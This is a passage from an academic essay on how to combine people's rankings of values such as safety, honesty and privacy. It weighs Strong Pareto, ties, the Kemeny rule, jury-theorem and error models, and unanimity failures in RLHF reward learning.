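Chloe prefers plan A to plan B, and Ana and Ben can't compare what those plans offer them, so nobody objects to ranking A above B. In the same way, B ranks above C because Ana prefers it, and C ranks above A because Ben prefers it, which makes the combined ranking a cycle.

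Hedden and Muñoz conclude that the No Objection Argument proves too much. They base Strong Pareto on the idea that overall value responds to each dimension, so improving a thing along one dimension makes it better when everything else is really equal. Indifferent residents meet this condition because they are equally well off with either site, but residents who can't compare the sites don't meet it. This is a further reason to record "I can't compare them" separately from a tie.

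Critics have also attacked Strong Pareto as applied to dimensions themselves. Ruth Chang argues that adding pleasure can make a life worse by unbalancing it. In reply, Hedden and Muñoz compare a life that scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning with one that scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. If the second life is worse because it is unbalanced, they argue, then balance is also a dimension, and the second life scores lower on it. If balance isn't a dimension, they see no reason to call the second life worse.

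Comparing balance between dimensions with equality between people reveals a weakness in the case for Strong Pareto with preferences. Suppose that a change raises Ana's welfare from 50 to 100 and leaves Ben's at 50. An egalitarian who values equality for its own sake might think the change makes things worse, although it harms nobody. Adding equality as a further dimension would preserve Strong Pareto for dimensions but not for people, because equality is not a person with a ranking. But someone who gives extra weight to the worst off, without valuing equality in itself, can keep Strong Pareto, because on that view every gain to anyone counts for something.

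In another objection, the philosopher Cristian Constantinescu suggests that adding two mildly insightful lines to a David Lodge novel may change its value too little to make it better. Hedden and Muñoz answer that a tiny improvement is still an improvement. The same answer supports Rabinowicz against Seidenfeld, since a benefit to three residents in a thousand is small but real. It doesn't apply to a panel in which three members in a thousand judge the north site better, because a small share of the panel's opinions is not a small amount of extra value in the site.

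### What surveyed rankings of values express

In the vocabulary of AI research, surveys of values collect preferences. Lera-Leri and colleagues call people's rankings "value preferences" and describe two tied values as "indifferently preferred". If these terms are taken literally, a respondent who ties safety and honesty doesn't mind which comes first. Strong Pareto should then hold, and a combined ordering that ties the two values against three people's wishes is faulty.

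The purpose of some of this research supports the same conclusion. Abia Alonso and colleagues want to correct the bias that arises when few residents vote on a city's budget. They cite work that combined the votes with society's values and produced a budget that satisfied both participants and non-participants to a high degree. If the aim is to satisfy residents, a researcher has no reason to disappoint three of them for the sake of seven who don't mind.

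But definitions in the same literature suggest that values are judgments. Abia Alonso and colleagues define a value as "a deeply held belief" that guides decisions by defining what is important and desirable. Their formal model represents a value as ratings of how good or bad it is to perform or avoid an action in a given context. For benevolence in a traffic accident, helping is rated 1 and failing to help is rated −1. An ordering of such beliefs by importance looks more like another belief than a wish.

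Abia Alonso and colleagues also argue, for different reasons than Rabinowicz, that methods for combining preferences don't apply directly to value systems. They say these methods treat each option as a single unit, whereas a value has an internal structure of ratings on which people may disagree. They also say researchers combining values care more about ethical properties and the needs of an application than about the classical conditions of social choice theory. Neither reason shows whether a tie expresses indifference or a judgment of equality, so the word "preferences" in these papers is weak evidence of what respondents meant.

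The survey questions are better evidence. If a question is about which value should matter more for society, people who answer differently contradict one another. "Equally" is as definite as any other answer, and Rabinowicz's case for accepting the majority's tie applies.

Many questionnaires ask how important a value is in the respondent's own life. These answers don't fit well into Rabinowicz's two main categories, preferences and value judgments. They are judgments, but each is about a different life, so they don't contradict each other and the argument for following the majority doesn't apply.

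These answers resemble votes on Rabinowicz's intermediate reading of elections, where each voter judges whether a proposal is good for that voter and the result is a judgment about what is good for the group. Each answer then describes one member of the group. If safety matters more than honesty in three people's lives, and the two matter equally in seven others' lives, it is natural to say that safety matters more in the ten lives taken together. Strong Pareto holds on this reading, even though every answer is a judgment.

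A useful test is therefore whether two respondents who give different answers could both be right. If the survey asks about their preferences, their welfare or the values that guide their own lives, both could be right, and a tie that violates Strong Pareto needs correcting. If it asks which value is more important for society, at most one of them is right, and a clear majority who rank the two values equally can justify the tie. List treats preferences, judgments and welfare as separate inputs that groups may combine, but this test does not follow those divisions.

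By this test, Strong Pareto is required for the European Values Study's question about how important religion is in respondents' own lives. The Dutch municipality asked residents what they found important for future decisions on energy policy, which is closer to a common question. But many of the ties in that survey came from the estimation method rather than from residents judging two values equal or being indifferent between them, so neither argument applies to those ties.

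Some philosophical views would make the distinction between values and preferences less clear, even for questions about society. Adler discusses ideal-advisor accounts, which hold that moral facts consist in what a community of advisors would prefer under ideal conditions. In Roderick Firth's version, an act is right if any ideal observer, who is impartial and knows all the non-moral facts, would approve of it. On these accounts, the advisors' preferences determine what is better, rather than being competing opinions about an independent fact. Adler finds it very plausible that defenders of such accounts would accept Weak Pareto.

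Survey respondents are not ideal advisors, so on these accounts their answers don't become moral facts. But someone could hold a similar view about politics, that a city's priorities simply are whatever its residents' priorities add up to. On that view, a resident who says that safety should come first helps make it the city's priority, and there is again a case for Strong Pareto. A researcher who accepts a tie because respondents were making judgments is assuming that their answers could be right or wrong, or at least that the group should treat them that way.

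When a survey's wording is ambiguous, how much the interpretation matters can depend on how the ordering will be used. If the ordering will only break deadlocks between equally balanced options, safety is chosen on both readings in the ten-person example, because Strong Pareto ranks it higher and Arrhenius's reasoning supports choosing it despite the tie. If the ordering will set weights or decide which objections succeed, the two readings lead to different decisions, so the researcher has to find out whether the seven people who tied the values were indifferent between them or judged them equal.

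## Asking whether a majority for equality is evidence of equality

Rabinowicz defends the majority's tie by arguing that every judgment deserves equal consideration. But if judgments can be right or wrong, one can also treat them as evidence of which ranking is probably correct. Suppose that 40 of 100 people rank safety above honesty, 60 tie them and nobody ranks honesty higher. The ranking closest to their answers overall is a tie. Whether those answers are evidence that the two values are equal depends on how people make mistakes, and the most plausible account of those mistakes suggests a small difference in favour of safety.

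### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's 1785 treatise on voting contains a defence of majority rule as well as the cycle described earlier. Suppose that a group has to judge whether a statement is true, that each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. Condorcet showed that the majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and that its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

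Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives the example of 100 people who are each right 60% of the time and who split 55 to 45 between two options. Each vote for the better option has a probability of 0.6, and each vote for the worse one has a probability of 0.4. The split is therefore (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, times as probable if the option with 55 votes is better than if the other one is, since the remaining factors cancel. Choosing the hypothesis that makes the observed answers most probable is called maximum likelihood estimation.

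It is easy to forget that the method depends on comparing hypotheses. In another of Young's examples, twelve jurors who are each right 60% of the time all vote to convict. Starting from even odds, Young puts the probability that the defendant is innocent at less than one in 50,000. But the probability that all twelve would convict an innocent person is 0.4^12, or about one in 60,000, and the probability that they would all convict a guilty person is only about one in 460. A unanimous vote to convict is therefore about 130 times as likely if the defendant is guilty, so the probability of innocence is about 0.8%.

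If some people are more likely to be right than others, the best rule weights each person's vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the person is right. On a central bank's committee, a member who has been right 90% of the time would get about 5.4 times the weight of a member who has been right 60% of the time. A survey of values has no record of how often each respondent has been right.

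Rabinowicz points out that the theorem applies to values only if value judgments can be correct or incorrect and people can be competent at making them. Young defends the idea of a correct answer mainly for cases where people share an aim but disagree about the means, such as central bankers who all want growth but disagree about interest rates. "Which policy would reduce crime most per dollar?" is a question of this kind, but "Which matters more for society, safety or honesty?" has a correct answer only if there are facts about what matters.

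### The Kemeny rule as an estimate of the true ranking

Condorcet extended the argument to rankings by treating each one as a set of pairwise judgments. Rabinowicz lists the assumptions:

- Everyone gives a strict ranking.
- Everyone is equally competent.
- Each person is equally competent on every pair.
- Whether a person is right about one pair is independent of whether they are right about another.
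- Different people's errors are independent.

In Young's example, 60 voters rank three policies against crime. Hiring police is ranked above longer sentences by 33 voters, longer sentences above training for ex-convicts by 42, and training above hiring police by 35, so the majorities form a cycle. For each possible ranking, Young counts how many of the 180 pairwise votes agree with it. If that count is s and each vote is right with probability p, the probability of the observed votes under that ranking is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(180 − s). Since p is above ½, the ranking with the highest count is the most likely one.

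The ranking "sentences, training, police" wins with 104 votes, followed by "police, sentences, training" with 100. The ranking with the most agreeing votes also has the fewest disagreeing ones, so it is the closest ranking under the Kemeny rule. At p = 0.6, the winner is about five times as likely as the runner-up. Condorcet found the right answer for three options but became confused with four or more, and Young found the general solution.

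Statisticians often express the same assumptions as a single formula, the Mallows model. The probability that someone gives a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs on which it differs from the true ranking and φ = (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.6, φ is ⅔, so each mistake makes a ranking a third less probable. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) proves that under this model the Kemeny rule needs no more respondents than any other rule to find the true ranking with a given reliability. The number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of items.

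All of this assumes strict rankings, a restriction that Rabinowicz calls unmotivated. Requiring the true ranking to be strict also rules out the answer at issue here, that two values are equal.

### Allowing equality as an answer

If ties are possible, a question comparing two values has three possible answers. In 2001, Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the jury theorem to choices among several options. According to Rabinowicz, they showed that the option with the most votes is more likely to be correct than any other option, though it may still be more likely wrong than right.

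A simple error model of this kind gives each person a probability of ½ of giving the true answer and ¼ of giving each wrong one. If safety and honesty are equal, the 60 ties and 40 answers for safety have a probability of (½)^60 × (¼)^40, or 2^−140. If safety is more important, the probability is (½)^40 × (¼)^60, or 2^−160. The answers are therefore 2^20, or about a million, times as probable if the two values are equal as they are if safety is more important.

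Rabinowicz objects that List and Goodin's approach ignores how similar the options are. If safety is more important, someone who gets this wrong should be more likely to rank it equal to the other value than below it. Distance-based methods can take this into account. Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, study surveys that ask for exchange rates, such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as burning a gallon of gasoline. They assume that an answer becomes exponentially less probable the farther it is from the truth. Multiplying the probabilities of everyone's answers then adds up the distances in the exponent, so the result with the smallest total distance from the answers is also the maximum likelihood estimate. They use this to justify their rules, although they doubt that such questions have an objective answer.

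Their proof leaves out the total by which each exponential term must be divided to make the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. One can ignore this total only if it is the same for every possible truth. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, calls this requirement balance and proves that it is essential. The Mallows model for strict rankings is balanced, because every strict ranking has the same number of other strict rankings at any given distance from it.

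Allowing ties removes the balance, because a tie is one step from either strict order, while the two strict orders are two steps apart. If each step multiplies an answer's weight by φ, the weights total 1 + 2φ when the values are equal and 1 + φ + φ² when safety is higher. The table shows how many of 100 people each model predicts will give each answer, with φ = ½ in the exponential model.

| | Safety higher | Tie | Honesty higher |
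|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely errors, values equal | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Equally likely errors, safety more important | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Exponential errors, values equal | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Exponential errors, safety more important | 57 | 29 | 14 |
| Actual answers | 40 | 60 | 0 |

The two models make the same predictions if the values are equal. If safety is more important, the exponential model makes a reversal half as likely as a tie. With this one change, the answers favour equality by only about 1.7 to one, instead of a million to one. If people are slightly less reliable, with φ = 0.6, the same answers favour "safety is more important" by almost four to one. A tie is still the closest ranking to the answers, but it is no longer the most likely one.

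For two values, the Kemeny rule becomes a maximum likelihood estimate again if we multiply the weight of every reported tie by 1 − φ before scaling the probabilities to add up to 1. But this assumes that people are reluctant to report ties, and the rating studies described earlier suggest that many people tie values too readily.

### Small differences that people don't notice

Neither model fits the answers well. With equally likely errors, about 25 people should have ranked honesty higher, whether the values are equal or safety is more important. The probability that nobody would is (¾)^100, about one in three trillion. The million-to-one advantage for equality therefore comes from comparing two explanations that are both almost certainly wrong. The exponential model does better if safety is more important, but the probability of no reversals is still about one in five million.

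A better explanation is that people don't notice small differences. In 1967, Rao and Kupper added a threshold to a standard model of paired comparisons. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) interprets this threshold as a judge's inability to discriminate between two items. Applied to safety and honesty, a threshold model works as follows:

1. Safety is more important than honesty by some amount D, which may be zero or negative.
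2. Each person perceives D plus an error of their own, which is equally likely to favour either value.
3. A person who perceives a difference larger than a threshold T ranks the favoured value higher. Anyone else reports a tie.

If D is zero, each strict answer is equally likely to favour safety or honesty. The probability that all 40 strict answers favour safety is then 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. The 60 ties don't affect this calculation, since they give no information about which value people would favour if they noticed a difference.

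Even someone who had been 99.9% sure that the values were equal should abandon that view after seeing these answers. If the alternative is that strict answers lean one way to an unknown degree, with every degree equally likely beforehand, the probability that all 40 favour safety is 1/41. This is about 27 billion times the probability under equality.

The ties help us estimate the size of the difference. If D were equal to T, half the respondents would notice it. Only 40% did, so the best estimate of D is below T, by about a quarter of a standard deviation if the errors follow a bell curve. There were also no reversals. When nobody in a sample of 100 gives an answer, a common rule of thumb is that at most 3% of the population would give it. Together with the 40% who ranked safety higher, this implies that D is at least about three quarters of T.

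On this model, safety probably ranks higher, by a margin most people don't notice. A tie is therefore defensible only if it means "about equal" rather than "exactly equal". How large a difference can count as "about equal" depends on the survey. A coarse rating scale or a hurried questionnaire raises the threshold for noticing a difference, so one that matters in practice could go unreported.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of strict answers, not on their share of the total:

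| People who rank safety higher | People who tie the values | Probability that all strict answers favour safety if the values are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,375 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 in 8 |
| 40 | 60 | about 1 in a trillion |

In all three cases, strong Pareto puts safety first and the Kemeny rule ties the values. But the cases differ greatly as evidence. One strict answer among 1,376 people is almost no reason to think safety is more important, and three among ten are only a weak reason.

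### Davidson's model

The statistician R. R. Davidson published another model of ties in 1970. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, describe it and extend it to comparisons of three or more items. Each item has a strength, here s for safety and h for honesty. The probabilities of the three answers are proportional to the following quantities:

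- s for "safety higher";
- h for "honesty higher";
- δ × √(s × h) for a tie, where δ measures how readily people report ties.

Ties are most likely when the strengths are equal, with probability δ/(2 + δ). If respondents compare every pair equally often, the estimated strengths rank the items as a points table would, with two points for a win and one for a tie. In the example, safety gets 140 points and honesty 60. With one answer for safety and 99 ties, safety would still lead 101 to 99. For two values, this method estimates equal strengths only if the strict answers split evenly.

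Because nobody ranked honesty higher, the estimated ratio of s to h has no upper limit. Firth and colleagues mention software that adds a mild penalty to keep such estimates finite. If one of the 60 people who tied the values had put honesty first instead, the ratio would be 40 and δ would be about 9.3, so about 82% of people would tie two equally strong values.

A ratio of 40 means that a person who gives a strict answer is 40 times as likely to choose safety as the other value, not that safety is 40 times as important. A small difference in importance can produce this ratio if people who notice it rarely get its direction wrong. For the same answers, the threshold model with bell-curve errors gives a D of about 80% of the smallest difference people report.

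### Shared bias

Lopsided answers could also come from a bias that respondents share. Suppose the values are equal, but a recent accident has made everyone think safety matters slightly more than it does. Each person's judgment then reflects the shared bias plus an error of their own, and the answers look exactly as they would if safety were more important by the same amount. A larger survey would measure the sum of the bias and any real difference more precisely, but couldn't separate the two. The jury theorem excludes this possibility by assuming independent errors, and Pivato notes that a large literature now studies what happens without that assumption.

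People may also influence one another. If the 40 who favour safety belong to eight groups of five, and the members of each group copy one another, the survey contains only eight independent strict judgments. The probability that all eight favour safety under equality is 1 in 256. This is still fairly strong evidence against equality, but much weaker than a probability of one in a trillion would be.

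Researchers can test for some biases. If the questionnaire always lists safety first, they can reverse the order for half the respondents. If position is the only reason safety ranks higher, strict answers in that half would favour honesty. But reversing the order doesn't remove biases people already have, such as those from their upbringing or the news.

Possible bias in the 40 strict answers weakens the case for a real difference, but it doesn't strengthen the case for equality. The 60 ties may also have a shared cause, such as a reluctance to rank two admirable values or a wish to finish the survey quickly. Someone who dismisses the strict answers as possibly biased needs a reason to trust the ties more.

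### Being close to the truth

Maximum likelihood treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Rabinowicz suggests a second goal, minimising the expected distance from the truth. A result's expected distance is the average of its distances from all the rankings that might be true, weighted by the probability of each. Pivato's framework includes both goals as special cases of maximising expected utility. Under the first, only the exact truth has any value, while under the second, a ranking's value declines with its distance from the truth.

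The two goals can favour different answers. Suppose the evidence gives a 49% probability that safety is more important, 49% that honesty is, and 2% that they are equal. Under the Kemeny–Snell distance, the expected distance is 0.98 for a tie and 1.00 for either strict order. Although the tie is almost certainly false, it does best on this measure because it can never be more than one step from the truth.

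Rabinowicz reports a proof that someone who knows nothing and considers all rankings equally likely minimises the expected Kemeny–Snell distance by tying everything. With two values, the expected distance is ⅔ for a tie and 1 for a strict order. Respondents who have no idea but want to avoid a large error could therefore sensibly report a tie, and a majority of such ties would be evidence of ignorance rather than equality.

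Minimising the expected distance doesn't justify the tie in the example with 100 people. If the threshold model is right and there is no shared bias, safety is almost certainly more important, so a tie is almost certainly one step from the truth. The same is true of rankings based on estimated strengths. Davidson and Solomon (1972), in *A Bayesian Approach to Paired Comparison Experimentation*, found that for many ways of measuring loss, the ranking with the smallest expected loss follows the estimated strengths, provided that the design and the prior beliefs are suitably balanced.

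The tie does better if the size of the difference matters. Suppose safety deserves 52% of the weight in a decision and honesty 48%. A system that weights them equally is off by two percentage points. If the system instead takes "safety ranks higher" to mean that safety wins every conflict, it effectively gives safety 100% of the weight and is off by 48 points. The Kemeny–Snell distance doesn't capture this, because it counts even the smallest real difference as a full step.

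Researchers can directly measure a ranking's distance from the truth when they know the true ranking. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues do this in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) to compare methods for ranking AI agents. They choose a true order, generate noisy test scores from it and count the pairs that each method puts in the wrong order. Nobody can test a survey of values this way, so its expected distance from the truth always depends on an assumed error model.

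### Rabinowicz's conjectures

Rabinowicz ends the 2011 paper with several conjectures about how well the search for the closest ranking finds the truth, and calls them "unproven and shaky". If respondents are competent and independent, the closest rankings should be more likely to be correct than any others. The probability that one of them is correct should exceed a single respondent's and approach 1 as the survey grows. Their expected distance from the truth should be smaller than a single respondent's and approach zero. (The paper has "higher" where the argument requires "lower".)

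For strict rankings, Caragiannis and colleagues later proved that the probability that the Kemeny rule finds the true ranking approaches one as the survey grows. This holds under the Mallows model and any other model in which a ranking becomes less probable with each additional pair in the wrong order. The expected distance from the true ranking then approaches zero, because it can't exceed the largest possible distance multiplied by the probability of error.

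Rabinowicz hoped to answer the remaining questions with the philosopher Stephan Hartmann. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) studied how well groups find the truth, but for logically linked statements instead of rankings. They concluded that the premise-based procedure described earlier works better than any other under some reasonable conditions. Endriss (2015), in *Truth-Tracking*, found "precious little research" on the accuracy of methods for combining judgments, all of it relying on strong limiting assumptions.

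When ties are allowed, a simple example shows that the conjectures about large surveys are false for the Kemeny rule. Suppose that safety really is more important than honesty and that each person independently answers as follows:

- 48% of the time, safety is higher.
- 42% of the time, the values tie.
- 10% of the time, honesty is higher.

These respondents meet both standards of competence that Rabinowicz proposes. They give the true answer more often than the one time in three expected from guessing, and the other answers are less likely the further they are from the truth. Their average distance from the truth is 0.42 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.62, which is below the average of ⅔ for someone who ties the values out of ignorance.

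Yet in a large survey the closest ranking will almost certainly be a tie, because fewer than half the respondents put safety first. As the survey grows, the probability that the result is correct approaches zero, compared with 48% for a single respondent, and its distance from the true ranking approaches 1. Choosing the most common answer, as in List and Goodin's theorem, would give the correct ranking here. But it would fail in the threshold model whenever the difference is real and most people don't notice it, because the most common answer would then be a tie.

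## Changing the method where unanimity must hold

If respondents state preferences or describe their own lives, a tie that violates Strong Pareto needs correcting, and there are four simple ways to do it. In the ten-person example, where the Kemeny rule ties safety and honesty above privacy, all four rank safety first, honesty second and privacy third. They differ in how they treat unanimous ties, small majorities and people who see no difference between two values.

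### Allowing only strict results

A researcher can let respondents tie values but allow only strict rankings as the combined ordering. In the ten-person example, the ranking S, H, P then wins with a total distance of 15, compared with 21 for the runner-up, H, S, P.

Strong Pareto now holds for any number of values. Suppose everyone ranks safety at least as high as honesty and someone ranks it higher, but a strict result puts honesty above safety. As with the ordinary Kemeny rule, swapping the two lowers the total distance. The swapped ranking is also strict, so the original wasn't the closest strict ranking. A strict result can't tie the two either, so it must put safety above honesty.

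A method that returns only strict orders violates Pareto indifference. If all ten people tie safety and honesty, the researcher still has to put one above the other, and both orders are equally far from the answers. Chebotarev and Shamis prove that no such method can always give equal places to items with equally good records. One of their examples has only three comparisons, which form a cycle: safety beats honesty, honesty beats privacy and privacy beats safety. In the order safety, honesty, privacy, the bottom value has beaten the top one and lost to the middle one, while the top value has beaten only the middle one and lost to the bottom one. By their condition, privacy should then rank above safety, and a similar objection applies to the other five strict orders.

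People who tie a pair also lose all influence over its order under this method. A tie is 1 away from either strict order, so it adds the same amount to every possible total. If two people rank safety above honesty, one ranks honesty above safety and a thousand tie them, safety comes first. Strong Pareto doesn't require that result, because one person disagrees.

### Charging nothing for breaking a respondent's tie

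Another option is to keep tied results but change what each disagreement costs:

| Respondent's answer | Result: safety higher | Result: tie | Result: honesty higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety higher | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty higher | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the ten-person example, S, H, P now costs 0 + 4 + 4 = 8, and the tied ranking still costs 11.

If safety and honesty are the only two values and nobody ranks honesty higher, putting safety first adds no penalty, while a tie adds a penalty of 1 for each person who ranks safety higher. Safety therefore comes first if even one person ranks it higher. This result requires the penalty for breaking a person's tie to be exactly zero. If it were 0.01, 101 people who tied the values would outweigh one person who ranked safety higher, and the method would return a tie.

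Strong Pareto also holds with more values. Suppose a ranking with the lowest possible total ties safety and honesty, although some people rank safety higher and nobody ranks honesty higher. Form two new rankings by replacing their shared level with a strict order that puts safety above honesty, and with the exact reverse of that order. For every pair, the penalty for a tie is the average of the penalties for the two strict orders, so the totals of the new rankings average to the original total. Since no total can be lower than the original, both must equal it. But the reversed ranking puts honesty above safety, and swapping them would lower its total, because the swap argument still works with these penalties. The original total therefore wasn't the lowest possible.

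This method gives every strict ranking the same total as the strict-results method, minus a fixed amount for the respondents' ties. The same strict rankings therefore have the lowest total, but the researcher can also return a tie when opposing answers balance. If all ten people tie safety and honesty, every result for that pair adds 0 to the total. Choosing the result with the most ties among those with the lowest total then restores Pareto indifference.

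These penalties no longer form a distance, because changing a tie to a strict order has a penalty of 0, although the two differ, and the reverse change has a penalty of 1. The method therefore can't be justified by Kemeny and Snell's axioms or by the aim of resembling the answers. For example, if one person ranks safety higher and 1,375 tie the values, "safety higher" counts as a perfect match for all 1,376 answers. Strong Pareto requires the same result, so a researcher who finds it unacceptable is objecting to Strong Pareto.

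### Averaging the positions

A third method orders the values by their average positions, with tied values again sharing the average of their places. In the ten-person example, safety is in position 1 for three people, 1.5 for five and 2.5 for two, so its average position is 1.55. Honesty averages 1.85 and privacy 2.6.

If everyone ranks safety at least as high as honesty and at least one person ranks it higher, safety has the better average position, because each person who ranks it higher places it at least one position ahead. If everyone ties the two, their averages are equal. Averaging positions therefore satisfies both Strong Pareto and Pareto indifference for any number of values.

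Rabinowicz's proof that no distance avoids the problem doesn't cover these averages. Two values' averages can differ by only 0.3 of a place, and the researcher turns the averages into a ranking only afterwards.

The average is the case p = 2 of the formula that Lera-Leri and colleagues use. They name unanimity among the good properties that designers of such methods aim for, but whether the formula satisfies Strong Pareto depends on p:

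| p | Safety | Honesty | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | anywhere from 1.5 to 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.85 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 1.89 | 2.33 |
| ∞, using midpoints | 1.75 | 2 | 2 |

For any finite p above 1, improving a value's position in one person's ranking improves its combined position, so Strong Pareto holds. At p = 1 the combined position is a median, which may not move, and here the computation could give honesty 1.5, tying it with safety.

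At p = ∞, honesty and privacy tie, although eight of the ten people rank honesty higher. Numbers other than the midpoints in the table also satisfy the formula. The largest gap, on privacy, can't be less than 1, so safety can be anywhere from 1.5 to 2 and honesty anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 without creating a larger one. A program could therefore rank honesty ahead of safety, which nobody in the survey does.

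Lera-Leri and colleagues' 0.05 margin for ties can also undo the repair. Suppose a survey covers only safety and honesty, and one person in 25 ranks safety higher while the rest rank them equally. The averages differ by only 0.04, so the margin makes them a tie. A researcher who needs Strong Pareto must drop this margin.

Averaging protects majorities less than the Kemeny rule does. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. The Kemeny rule returns the majority's ranking, with blue first. Averaging puts red first, because the average positions are 1.6 for red, 1.8 for blue and 2.6 for green.

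Green causes this reversal. Everyone ranks it directly below red, and without it blue would win by three votes to two. A survey designer could have the same effect by splitting a value into two similar ones, such as "personal security" and "public security".

### Breaking ties after finding the closest ranking

The last method starts with the ordinary Kemeny result, then orders the values within each tied level using only the strict answers. In the ten-person example, three people rank safety above honesty and nobody ranks honesty above safety, so safety moves ahead. If a level contains three or more values, the strict answers may form a cycle. The researcher can then apply the penalties from the table above to that level alone, again choosing the result with the most ties among those with the lowest total penalty.

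This method satisfies Strong Pareto. If some people rank safety above another value and nobody ranks it below, the Kemeny rule at worst ties the two, and the tie-break then ranks safety higher. Values that everyone ties stay tied.

The order of the levels still depends on everyone's answers, including ties, so this method can disagree with the others. Suppose that fifteen people answer as follows:

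- Three answer P, S, H.
- Four answer S, H, P.
- Two answer H, P, S.
- Three tie P and S and put H below them.
- Three put H first and tie P and S below it.

The Kemeny rule ties privacy and safety and puts honesty last, with a total distance of 37. Five people rank privacy above safety and four do the opposite, so the tie-break gives the order privacy, safety, honesty. The two methods that ignore ties return safety, honesty, privacy. Averaging puts safety first, with an average rank of 1.87, and ties the other two at 2.07.

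Breaking ties afterwards also lets a researcher publish the tied ranking and keep the tie-break as a separate instruction. That suits Arrhenius's case of a panel that must name one best site. But even a tiny difference among the strict answers, such as ten against nine in a survey of a thousand, breaks a tie that has overwhelming support.

### When reward learning overrules everyone

AI developers face a related problem when they train chatbots on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model that gives each response a score. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. If r(x) is the score of the response a person prefers and r(y) the score of the other, the standard Bradley–Terry method adds a penalty of

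log(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

and looks for the scores with the smallest total penalty.

This method satisfies unanimity if every response can have any score and people compare all pairs equally often. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under these conditions it ranks responses by how often they win their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. Ranking by average position gives the same order, so in the ten-person example the method would rank safety first, then honesty, then privacy.

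A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the responses. This limits the rankings it can produce. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. It proves that, with these rewards, the Bradley–Terry method and a broad family of similar methods can rank response b above response a even though every person ranks a above b. This violates Weak Pareto as well as Strong Pareto. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) identifies an incorrect value in the proof, but the theorem still holds when the value is corrected.

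Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show the cause with one person and three responses. Here is a version with numbers. The person gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1:

| Response | Features | Person's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

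The person ranks A first, C second and B third. The overall size of the fitted weights is fixed, so more weight on one feature means less on the other. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others mainly on the first feature. The best fit gives that feature a weight of about 1 and the second only about 0.06, which puts B above C. With several people, disagreement can have the same effect as the fixed size, because the fit heavily penalizes large score differences that someone disagrees with.

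This failure comes from the limited set of possible results. Ties aren't the cause, since Ge and colleagues assume strict rankings throughout. They show that even the Kemeny rule can violate Weak Pareto when it must choose from the rankings that a linear reward can produce. The swap argument fails because swapping two responses may give a ranking that no set of weights produces. This problem can arise when a developer turns an ordering of values into a model that scores responses, but not when ordering a list of five or eighteen values.

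Interpreting the comparisons as judgments does not help either. Rabinowicz's defence of ties concerns Strong Pareto, and it gives no reason to reverse an order that everyone endorses.

### Restoring unanimity in reward learning

Ge and colleagues propose a method called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The method scores each response by how many others that response beats in majority votes, then fills the ranking from the top. It gives each place to the highest-scoring remaining response that some set of reward weights can put there without reversing any unanimous preference. The method satisfies Weak Pareto, and it returns the majority's ranking when the majority votes are consistent and a linear reward can produce that ranking. It needs to know which pairs are unanimous, because Ge and colleagues prove that no method using only the majority winner of each pair can guarantee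 Weak Pareto for linear rewards.

A researcher combining values could borrow the "subject to" constraint and choose, from the rankings that satisfy Strong Pareto, the one closest to people's responses. This changes the Kemeny result only where the condition applies, but a single dissenting person can undo the change. If three people rank safety above honesty and seven tie them, safety comes first. If an eleventh person ranks honesty above safety, the condition no longer applies and the result goes back to a tie.

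Combining two groups that agree can also change the result. Suppose a second group has six people for safety and five for honesty. Each group's result puts safety first, but the combined group has nine answers for safety, seven ties and five for honesty, so the closest ranking is a tie. Ge and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency when they imposed Weak Pareto on the Kemeny rule for linear rewards.

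Later researchers looked for solutions closer to ordinary training. Nasipuri and colleagues report that Xiao and colleagues (2025) satisfied both unanimity and majority consistency by using majority votes in the Bradley–Terry penalty, but did so for rewards without a restricted form. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues also found that ordinary reward learning respects consistent majorities if only one person labels each comparison. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies unanimity to the chatbot's behaviour instead of its reward scores. If everyone ranks one response above another, the chatbot must be at least as likely to give the first. This requirement is weaker because equal probabilities satisfy it.

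Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a simple neural network of any fixed width of at least two. For linear rewards, they restored unanimity by changing the data. The comparisons must cover all directions in the feature space evenly, and the two responses must always differ by the same amount. Developers can rescale the differences, but even coverage may require new comparisons. The proof also assumes perfectly even coverage rather than a finite sample.

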